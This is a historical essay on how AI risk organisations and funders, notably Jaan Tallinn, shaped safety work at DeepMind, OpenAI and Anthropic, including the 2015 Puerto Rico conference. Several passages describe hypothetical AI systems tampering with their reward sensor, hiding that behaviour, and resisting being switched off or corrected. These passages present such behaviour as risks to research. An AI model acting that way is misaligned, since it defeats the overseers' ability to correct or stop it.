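# How the AI risk community and its funders helped create safety teams at AI labs

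## The AI risk community and the labs in 2014

An AI safety team is a group of employees at an AI lab whose main job is research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. "AI lab" here means a company or nonprofit, such as DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds state-of-the-art AI systems. Much of a safety team's work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In 2014 hardly anyone at a lab did this work full time.

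In 2014, the AI risk community was a small number of researchers, organisers and donors outside the labs who treated harm from very capable AI as a serious problem when most of the AI field did not. Between 2014 and 2022, some of them took jobs at the labs, and some paid for research or for a say in how a lab ran. It is hard to tell how much of the labs' safety work would have happened without them, because the labs were growing fast anyway and a few of their leaders had worried about the same problem from early on.

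### The worry about advanced AI

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the worry about advanced AI most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The funder Open Philanthropy summarised his argument the following year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If people one day built a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, a machine far more intelligent than any human might soon follow. That machine could gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and its objectives would then shape what happened. If those objectives did not match human interests, nobody could correct them, and humanity might die out.

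Bostrom's best-known illustration is a factory whose managers give an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The goal has no stopping point and no list of things to leave alone, so a sufficiently capable AI converts the Earth into paperclips, and then a growing share of the universe. This can happen even if the AI understands the managers, because it pursues the exact goal they gave it, which omits nearly everything they care about.

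Nobody expected that particular disaster, and a machine-learning researcher could easily dismiss it. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, gave an example closer to the labs' own work in a 2016 essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as the earlier report. DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari games by choosing whatever controller inputs raised its score. It used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A much stronger learner of the same type, working outside a video game, might find that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from switching off or repairing the system. That would be a correct solution to the mathematical problem. The behavior might also stay hidden until the system was quite sophisticated, which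 makes it hard to test for.

Open Philanthropy listed several weaknesses in the argument. No one knew when machines of this kind would arrive. Narrower systems, such as ones good at analysing scientific papers but not at strategy or persuasion, might change the world first, and that would change the nature of the risk. Advanced AI might not be an agent that picks actions to reach a goal. A system with a faulty goal might set its own reward to the maximum and do nothing else of consequence. Progress from below human level to above it could also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

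Open Philanthropy's staff accepted all this but still favored preparing, because the stakes were so large and the scenario was at least plausible. They also considered a more practical objection, that researchers closer to the event would understand the danger better and make early work redundant. They answered that a research field takes many years to mature, so someone has to start before the need is obvious. This is an argument for field-building, which means spending to increase the number and standing of people who work on a subject. It explains more of what the community's funders did next than the paperclip scenario does.

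The AI risk community's main research groups concentrated on the risk of losing control of AI and paid much less attention to states or other groups using it as a weapon or for social control. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Silicon Valley lab of the Chinese company Baidu and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the military and strategic effects of AI might be among the most understudied serious risks.

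*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Within two years, Musk and Altman were helping to start OpenAI.

### The organisations

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the community's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. By the institute's own account, Yudkowsky had realised by 2003 that aligning such machines with human values would be a problem in itself, and most of the institute's research moved to that problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Private donors funded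 it. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reported $1,237,557 in contributions for 2014, including about $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation and about $105,000 from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and two other donors put up $200,000 to match smaller gifts.

Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he founded at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, funded it at first. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the Oxford school that Martin endowed supplied £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million over the next few years. Early on, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI came to focus on AI more or less by accident. Bostrom was writing a book about existential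 risks, those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It also had early contact with a lab through Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind, who spoke at FHI's January 2011 conference, where attendees could read a draft of Bostrom's manuscript. FHI closed in April 2024 after a long conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

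Cambridge had a counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), but in 2014 it was not yet much of a research centre. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn founded it in 2012. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a progress report on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that Tallinn gave the seed money. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, ran CSER part-time. The centre had a list of distinguished names attached to it, including Stephen Hawking's, but its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

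The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was newer still. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates its founding to March 2014 and lists five founders: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Tallinn. It held its launch event at MIT that May. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who did the work, and FLI had no large budget until Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in early 2015.

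In 2014 Open Philanthropy had access to a great deal of money, but it made no AI grants until 2015. It began as part of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and distributed money for Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Like many people in this history, its staff had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. They had been talking to MIRI on and off since 2011, and in 2013 Karnofsky took two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Amodei, to question MIRI about its strategy. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

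These organisations were separate, but the same few people were involved in several of them. Tallinn had helped to found two and was a leading donor to a third.

### The labs

In 2014 the two labs that mattered most to this community both belonged to Google. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of building general intelligence, and Google bought it in January 2014. Google's own engineers had started Google Brain, a research group in California, in 2011 to work on deep learning, which means training large artificial neural networks on data. OpenAI did not exist yet; Musk, Altman and others announced it as a nonprofit in December 2015.

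Few people moved between these labs and the AI risk organisations. As late as 2016, Karnofsky saw little overlap between the risk organisations' staff and people with real experience in mainstream AI research. Some private labs had expressed what he called "informal interest" in the risks, but he thought the field's culture and institutions gave researchers little reason to go further. The divide was partly intellectual, because MIRI's research relied on mathematics and formal logic and made little use of deep learning, the approach the labs favoured.

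### Money and people before 2015

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a post for the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated that the world spent $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI. Its estimates for 2015 and 2016 were $3.28 million and $6.56 million. By comparison, equity deals with AI start-ups totaled about $5 billion in 2016, according to provisional data from AI Impacts, a research project that republished the post.

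Farquhar got these figures by adding up the budgets of organisations that said they worked on AI safety, or that people in the field pointed out to him. If AI was only part of an organisation's work, he estimated the share from its list of projects. He tried to count money when researchers spent it, not when a donor announced it, which may be why his 2014 total is lower than the incomes of the two institutes would suggest. MIRI alone took in over $1.2 million that year, and FHI's budget, only part of which went on AI, had been about $1 million the year before.

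The lab figures are much less certain. Farquhar asked some researchers how much of their time they spent on safety, asked outsiders about others, and multiplied by roughly $300,000 per person per year, including overheads and computing. From this he estimated that industry researchers first became involved in 2015. Even at the end of 2016, he estimated that DeepMind had only three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new, and that Google Brain and OpenAI had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. DeepMind had not confirmed its number.

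His totals cover only spending on work that set out to reduce the risk of catastrophe from very capable machines. He left out research on software verification, auditing or transparency done for other reasons, so an engineer at Google who made AI systems more reliable would not be counted. Very few people were doing the work he counted in 2014. MIRI began the year with one full-time technical researcher and had four by the following March, and FHI had made its two technical hires.

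### Four routes into a lab

People outside a lab could affect its safety work by owning shares in the lab, giving money, making the subject more respectable, or supplying staff.

Investors in a young company can expect some of the founders' time. Tallinn had taken this route with DeepMind, investing before Google bought it. A large enough stake may also bring votes or a board seat. But the investment pays for everything the company does, including making its systems more powerful, and the investor can lose this influence when a bigger company buys the firm.

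Donors had no obvious way to make a grant to a team inside Google, but they could fund a nonprofit lab, with conditions attached, or university researchers whose results and students might later reach the labs. But the whole field's spending in 2014 would have paid for fewer than six researchers at a lab, at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each.

AI safety's lack of respectability was an obstacle. Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the start, remembered "sneers of derision" at many of the topics it took up. AI practitioners doubted that there was any science in AI safety, so FHI's researchers published at the practitioners' conferences. A manager who wanted to hire a safety researcher had to persuade colleagues, which was easier once well-known computer scientists had said that the subject deserved work. FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 to try to win such support. But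 Karnofsky believed that efforts to publicize AI risk had already contributed to crude and inaccurate press coverage.

The last route was hiring, because a lab that decided to start a safety team in 2015 had very few candidates who knew the existing work, and most of them were in or near the community. MIRI was trying to produce more. By March 2015 it had 14 local groups around the world studying its research problems, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. Several researchers moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016, which did not add anyone to the field. Farquhar warned that his spending totals exaggerated the effect of these moves, since the same person could cost about ten times as much at a lab. But he also allowed that a researcher might be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than anywhere else.

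## An investor's route: Jaan Tallinn, DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped start CSER and FLI, also bought shares in two of the labs. At first he doubted that AI was dangerous. A four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009 changed his mind, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Through MIRI he then met many of the field's leading people, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

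By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He told Semafor that his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". When an investor who worries about AI risk buys shares that an indifferent investor would have bought, the founders have one fewer shareholder pressing them to move fast. This assumes that the lab would have raised about the same sum anyway. Otherwise, the worried investor's money has made the lab bigger.

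An investor's influence also shrinks over time, because existing shareholders own a smaller part of a company whenever it issues new shares. AI labs raise money from investors often because computing power is expensive. If an investor starts with 10% of a lab and buys nothing more, and the lab sells 15% of itself in each of five later rounds, the investor ends up with 10% × 0.85⁵, or about 4.4%.

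### A small stake in DeepMind

Tallinn's fund took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million in early money, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article on the struggle for control between the two companies. Some accounts name Tallinn and Thiel together as the people who funded DeepMind, which Tallinn has called "moderately misleading".

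Tallinn was already worried about superhuman AI when he bought shares in DeepMind, having met Yudkowsky the year before the company existed. His investment is therefore a real case of the AI risk community's money going into a lab. Another common version reverses the order of events, as when Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn's experience as a DeepMind investor first made him worry.

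The AI risk community's conference helped DeepMind find its first big investor, Thiel, but he wanted AI to advance faster. Thiel was one of MIRI's larger donors, and Hassabis got to know him through the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. In a talk at the 2009 summit, Thiel had said that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear. He worried that the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to escape economic decline.

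Semafor describes Tallinn as an early backer and board member of DeepMind. A director hears the founders' plans and can argue with them. But a 1% shareholder can't block a sale or dictate its terms, and safety conditions entered DeepMind's contracts when the company was sold.

### The sale to Google

The fullest account of the sale is *The Infinity Machine*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. The company had enough money when it started in 2010 but gradually ran short. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis resented the time he spent raising funds. He was not keen to join Google, but a rich parent company would free him from fundraising.

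Elon Musk, another DeepMind investor, may have accidentally brought Google in by boasting about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after a conversation in which Mark Zuckerberg seemed no more excited by AI than by virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

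*DeepMind and Google* puts the price Google paid for DeepMind at $600 million. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Knowles's (2026) review of Mallaby's book, puts it at $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million. On those figures, Hassabis owned about a fifth of the company, and Tallinn's 1% was worth roughly $6 million. Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return. Tallinn's fund invested later, presumably at a higher share price, so its return was probably lower.

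DeepMind's founders got Google to agree to two safety terms when it bought the company. Google would not put DeepMind's technology to military use, and it would set up an ethics and safety board. *DeepMind and Google* reported that, under a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the board would control any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, meaning a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In principle, Google would therefore not have the final say over DeepMind's most important product.

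By Mallaby's account, Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of the three founders to press Google for the board. Tallinn may well have encouraged the founders to ask for safeguards, but they had the bargaining power, because Google wanted the team, the team could refuse to come, and there were two other bidders. Ordinary shareholders mostly care about the price, and on price alone Facebook should have won.

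The AI risk community may still have influenced the sale terms, because Hassabis had been in contact with its members since at least FHI's 2011 conference. Any influence it had probably came from persuading founders, and Tallinn's shares added little to that.

The investors may have had a larger effect by not funding DeepMind enough to keep it independent. The lab sold itself partly because nobody who shared its founders' worries would or could provide the money. Thiel had stopped investing. Musk was interested, but Hassabis had reason to doubt that Musk could raise enough. Tallinn planned to displace investors who were indifferent to the risks, but the sums he put into DeepMind were far too small, and a corporation displaced him once the lab needed serious computing power.

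### What became of the terms

The safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, nineteen months after the sale. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. The attendees reached no agreement.

The plan depended on having only one project to oversee. Hassabis hoped to gather the best AI developers into a single team, something like the Manhattan Project, which could take its time over safety because it had no serious rival. A board of eminent outsiders suited such a project, provided its members were content to supervise. Musk had lost the bidding for DeepMind and was still bitter. Within four months, he and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited them in good faith and that they used what they had heard at the meeting "to double-cross him".

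The choice of board members looks like a clear mistake in hindsight, but it was hard to avoid. The board was supposed to stand up to Google, so it needed people with their own money, fame and technical contacts, and those people were also the best able to start a competing lab.

DeepMind's founders spent roughly the next four years looking for a substitute. They wanted an independent legal structure, at one point something like a nonprofit's, because they believed no single company should control AI that powerful. Meanwhile Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin, who best understood DeepMind's purpose, had stepped back from Google's daily business, and Mallaby records considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The founders' efforts had largely stopped by about 2019. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks.

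The ban on military use lasted longer, at least formally. Google's AI principles, published in 2018, ruled out work on weapons. *Time* reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 objecting to Google's contracts with military organisations. Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025.

The two terms dealt with who would control a finished system and what it could be used for. Neither obliged DeepMind to hire safety researchers or fund safety research. Farquhar estimated that DeepMind still had only a handful of full-time safety researchers nearly three years after the sale. The negotiations may have made safety a more natural subject inside the company, but the board itself did not direct any research.

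### Gifts and an offer to OpenAI

After the sale, Tallinn looked for other ways to use his money on companies. He met regularly with Amodei and others at OpenAI and offered to pay for safety research there, but in the end put no money in, according to Semafor. Kahn had earlier listed him among OpenAI's first backers, which seems to be wrong.

Tallinn did pay directly for safety work at Faculty, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. His investment company, Metaplanet, already owned just under 9% of Faculty. He also gave it cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and about $316,000 in March 2020. He kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and converting it first would have incurred tax and reduced the gift.

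Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Kahn that the money had helped the company hire several AI safety experts. They worked on whether today's systems are fair, private, robust and explainable. Tallinn argued that the same techniques might one day help people see what a smarter-than-human system was trying to do.

Faculty was not building the most advanced AI, so we can learn little from the gift about how a leading lab would have responded. Still, the gift of about $750,000, made for a specific purpose, led Faculty to hire safety staff. Tallinn was already a large shareholder, and he would not have needed to make the gift if his shares had been enough to get those people hired.

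### Anthropic's first investors

Tallinn's next opportunity came when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the group left partly because it thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Accounts differ on how Tallinn became involved. Semafor reports that he heard Amodei was leaving and contacted him immediately. *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (Forbes.kz, 2026) reports that Amodei approached Tallinn while looking for investors in early 2021. Both could be true, since the two men had known each other for years.

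Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. The company's announcement in May 2021 also named Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks from technology, also took part. Unlike DeepMind's early funding, much of the money came from people who took AI risk seriously, and the founders wanted a lab organised around safety research from the beginning.

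Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the best-known donors in effective altruism, led Anthropic's second funding round in April 2022. The round raised $580 million, most of it from him and his associates, and Tallinn invested again. FTX collapsed that November, and prosecutors later showed that Bankman-Fried had been spending its customers' deposits. In 2024, the administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The largest early stake bought with supposedly safety-minded money therefore went to ordinary investors.

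The early investors got very little formal control. Tallinn passed up a board seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, whom he trusted to represent his worries. Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who was working at Open Philanthropy, joined the board and stayed until 2024. (Open Philanthropy's former head, Holden Karnofsky, later took a job at Anthropic.) Bankman-Fried received non-voting shares and no board seat. Amodei later said he had heard enough about how Bankman-Fried worked to want to keep him at a distance.

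Anthropic later treated much bigger investors in a similar way. Amazon invested about $8 billion in instalments from 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Amazon valued its holding at $74.2 billion, with $42.2 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock. In 2023 Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose a growing share of its directors.

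An investor who trusts the founders should like this arrangement, because it protects them from shareholders who want growth at any cost. But it also protects the founders from shareholders who want more caution, so Tallinn could not easily pressure the company he had helped fund.

Anthropic's founders would probably have found funding without Tallinn, since they were well known in the field and had already left OpenAI. But in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, a lab that put safety research ahead of products would have seemed a strange investment to most venture capitalists. Google's $300 million and Amazon's first billions came two years later. Without Tallinn and the others in the first round, Anthropic might have started smaller, or accepted investors who demanded voting rights and an earlier product. That would be a bigger effect on the labs' safety work than his DeepMind shares seem to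 have had.

Tallinn had doubts about it even then. He was glad to see a lab focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation" and worried that one more competitor might speed everybody up.

### Tallinn's own verdict

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Musk signed it, but Anthropic and the other labs Tallinn had funded did not. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

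Tallinn was disappointed, telling Semafor that "Plan A failed." The labs' leaders were concerned in private, he said, but in public they tried to avoid any step that would deal with the problem. He thought the leading companies were moving so fast that even the conscientious ones could no longer keep AI under control. He said he was not sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be doing such dangerous work, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a new model.

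He called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and he did not think it had deceived him or dropped its safety work. He credited it for Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, and for holding back its chatbot, Claude, which it could have released much earlier.

Refusing to sign one letter is weak evidence about a company's intentions, and Anthropic said at the time that it was glad people were debating different approaches to safety. But Tallinn was judging the plan by its original purpose, to make AI development as a whole safer. Anthropic could publish research, test its models and delay a release, but it could not make OpenAI or Google wait. By Mallaby's account, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar, so even a product Anthropic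 was holding back added to the pressure to release.

Tallinn's plan to slow the whole field would have required cautious investors to hold real power in every leading lab at once. He owned about 1% of DeepMind until Google bought it, played a larger part in Anthropic's early funding but had no board seat of his own, and had no stake in OpenAI. The labs soon needed more money for computing power than any group of worried individuals could provide.

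### The flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, and the price closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The amount raised was more than 650 times what Tallinn's round had raised five years earlier. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was worth about $1.6 trillion by the end of the first week, and that Menlo and Lightspeed, two venture capital firms that invested later than Tallinn, each had a stake of about $25 billion.

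The value of Tallinn's own stake is less certain. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at about $18 billion but gives no source. If that figure is right, he owns a little over 1% of Anthropic, about the same fraction as he once owned of DeepMind, and the stake is worth about twenty times his entire fortune in 2019, which one business publication estimated at $900 million. Anthropic's staff together hold far more, with options and other share awards worth over $270 billion at the first day's closing price.

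A holding of that size gives Tallinn hardly any say in how Anthropic runs, but he can sell it much more easily than shares in a private company. He has given money to AI safety groups for well over a decade, and even a small part of $18 billion would far exceed the $1.75 million that the whole field spent in 2014. The investment may turn out to have been a very good way to raise money for safety research outside the labs, although that was not the reason he gave for making it.

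Tallinn's investments in AI have not softened his views. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI was not kept under human control (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He said that AI was now helping to build more AI and that this process had to stop. He called for a moratorium on training new models, during which companies could keep using the ones they had.

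Tallinn was probably going against his own financial interest when he argued for a freeze on training. Some critics dismiss the industry's calls for regulation as an attempt by the biggest developers to protect their lead, and a freeze would leave Anthropic with some of the best models on the market. But much of Anthropic's share price presumably depends on models it has yet to build. Tallinn also cited as a sign of progress that the Trump administration had stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

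## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI brought nearly 80 people to a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to talk about the future of AI. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round six years later, paid for the conference. The attendees included DeepMind's three founders, some of the best-known academics in AI, economists, lawyers and much of the AI risk community. Tallinn already had a small say in DeepMind through his shares, and with the conference he and FLI were trying to make safety research respectable across the whole field.

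In *2015*, FLI's review of the year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end essentially everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research on it. Most of the participants who later did safety research at labs were already committed to it when they arrived, so the conference may not be the reason labs began hiring safety researchers over the next two years.

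### The organisers and their guests

*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Four worked for Google: DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. Norvig had written the standard AI textbook with another member, Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Two other members, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, had chaired a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading AI research society. Max Tegmark was the only FLI founder on the committee. Viktoriya Krakovna, János Kramár and other FLI people were the local organisers.

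The committee gave the meeting a respectability that FLI, then less than a year old, could not have given it alone. Two committee members, Norvig and Horvitz, seem not to have attended. Neither appears in the caption to the group photograph or in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies.

The booklet covers 77 people. Eleven of them worked at Google or DeepMind, and about as many worked at MIRI or FHI, although those two institutes were tiny. Several of the guests from Google were not researchers. Kent Walker was the company's general counsel, Betsy Masiello worked on public policy, and Charina Choi was helping to write its AI strategy.

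CSER, which helped organise the conference, says Tallinn funded it (CSER, 2015). FLI's page credits Tallinn, FLI and CSER jointly with "funding and organizational support".

FLI invited no journalists and held the meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which it took to mean that nobody could share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. It did this so that people could speak candidly. A computer scientist who speculated about superintelligence in front of a reporter could easily be quoted under a headline about killer robots. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that FLI had planned the event for at least six months without telling the press, and that it would not provide a complete list of attendees afterwards. Because of this secrecy, much of what is publicly known about the discussions comes from the organisers.

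### What the sessions asked

After a morning of overview talks, the first long session, on Saturday afternoon, covered the least contentious subject, jobs. Participants discussed how society could get the economic benefits of AI while limiting the harm to workers. On Monday morning, lawyers and philosophers discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system goes wrong. The organisers suggested that if self-driving cars halved road deaths, their makers would be sued over the remaining deaths and not thanked for the lives saved. Walker was on that panel.

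The two sessions on Sunday dealt with very capable AI. In the morning, Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon spoke on whether and when anyone would build human-level AI. The organisers asked that questions about what would happen next, and about whether machines would have goals, wait until the afternoon, so a researcher could talk about timelines without taking a position on the danger.

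The afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine repeatedly improves its own design and soon far exceeds human ability. The speakers were Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk. Legg, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge joined the panel. The panel was to consider the likely outcomes, whether people could contain such a system, and whether "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a machine whose goals stay good for humans, was feasible.

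Selman doubted the premise. He told Popular Science that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood the problem of scaling better than newcomers did. He argued that a program may be able to do something in principle but never do it in practice, because the number of possibilities it must handle can grow exponentially while its resources do not. If so, giving a machine more computing power or letting it rewrite itself would not produce a sudden jump in ability. Legg was the only one of the eight who worked at a lab.

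### A letter that almost anyone could sign

FLI released the open letter on 11 January (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes the text, which is short and cheerful. The signatories looked forward to the possible end of disease and poverty. They recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "superintelligence", and the closest it comes to a warning is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls".

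A researcher could sign the open letter without believing that human-level AI was near, or even possible. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, and they did not promise to hire anybody or spend money.

Most of the substance was in an attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Daniel Dewey was a technical researcher at FHI. Kramár and Richard Mallah of FLI contributed heavily, and commenters included Hassabis, Horvitz and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI. *Research priorities* covers short-term problems first, beginning with unemployment and the law. It then divides the computer science research into verification, validity, security and control.

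Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Validity means ensuring that a system that meets those requirements doesn't still behave badly, which can happen because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" borrows an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely, so the designer should have asked for a clean floor. Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system, and control means making sure that people can still step in once it is running.

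The authors then used the same four headings for the long term, where the problems became much stranger:

- **Verification:** a machine that rewrites itself would have to check its successor, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a powerful formal system from vouching in the obvious way for another one like it.
- **Validity:** a very capable learner might seize control of its own reward signal. One possible remedy was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do.
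- **Security:** engineers might need a "container" to protect the world from the system inside it.
- **Control:** a machine with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish. Researchers call a system that does not resist shutdown or correction "corrigible", and they did not know how to build one.

MIRI was working on several of these problems, and the document cites its technical reports. A mainstream computer scientist might have dismissed the problems if they had come from MIRI alone, but in the document they looked like harder versions of problems that software engineers already had.

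"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. Homeowners buy insurance because the chance of a fire is not negligible, even though they don't expect one, and the paper argued that the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks was also too large to ignore. It noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The insurance comparison supports the modest budget the paper called for, but it is less helpful for deciding how to spend the money. An insurer pays out on agreed terms, but research on a machine that nobody yet knows how to build may turn out to be useless.

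"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discussed the intelligence explosion only at the very end, where it also quoted the AAAI panel's report of "overall skepticism" about the idea.

Tegmark later gave practical reasons for putting near-term problems first. In an interview published as Davey's *Transcript* (2017), he argued that people who cannot build a reliable laptop cannot hope to build a trustworthy superintelligence. He also thought that a long-term effort would need many talented researchers, and that the way to get them was to fund concrete work first and let a community form around it. The short-term work was worth doing in itself, but it was also field-building, because Tegmark expected it to produce people who would later take on the long-term problems.

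The careful wording did not satisfy everyone. In the later published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) still felt they had to reject the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

### The signatures from the labs

More than 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January, including all three DeepMind founders and about six other Google employees, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The list grew to more than 11,000 names. At least four more DeepMind employees signed: Laurent Orseau, Dominik Grewe, Trevor Back and Tom Schaul. Other signatories included Norvig, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton from Google, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, also worked at the University of Toronto. Neither he nor LeCun is in the conference booklet, so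 the letter reached important people who had not been at the meeting.

DeepMind's three founders signed the letter and were also among its ten named authors when the AAAI's magazine printed it as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015).

The long list of signatures can't be read as a count of researchers who had come to share Bostrom's worry, because people could sign the letter without fearing machine intelligence. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, signed it. He also called that fear a "Frankenstein complex", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The list was probably more useful inside the labs, where a manager hoping to hire a safety researcher could now point out that Hinton, LeCun and Norvig all thought research of this general kind was worth doing.

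### Musk's ten million dollars

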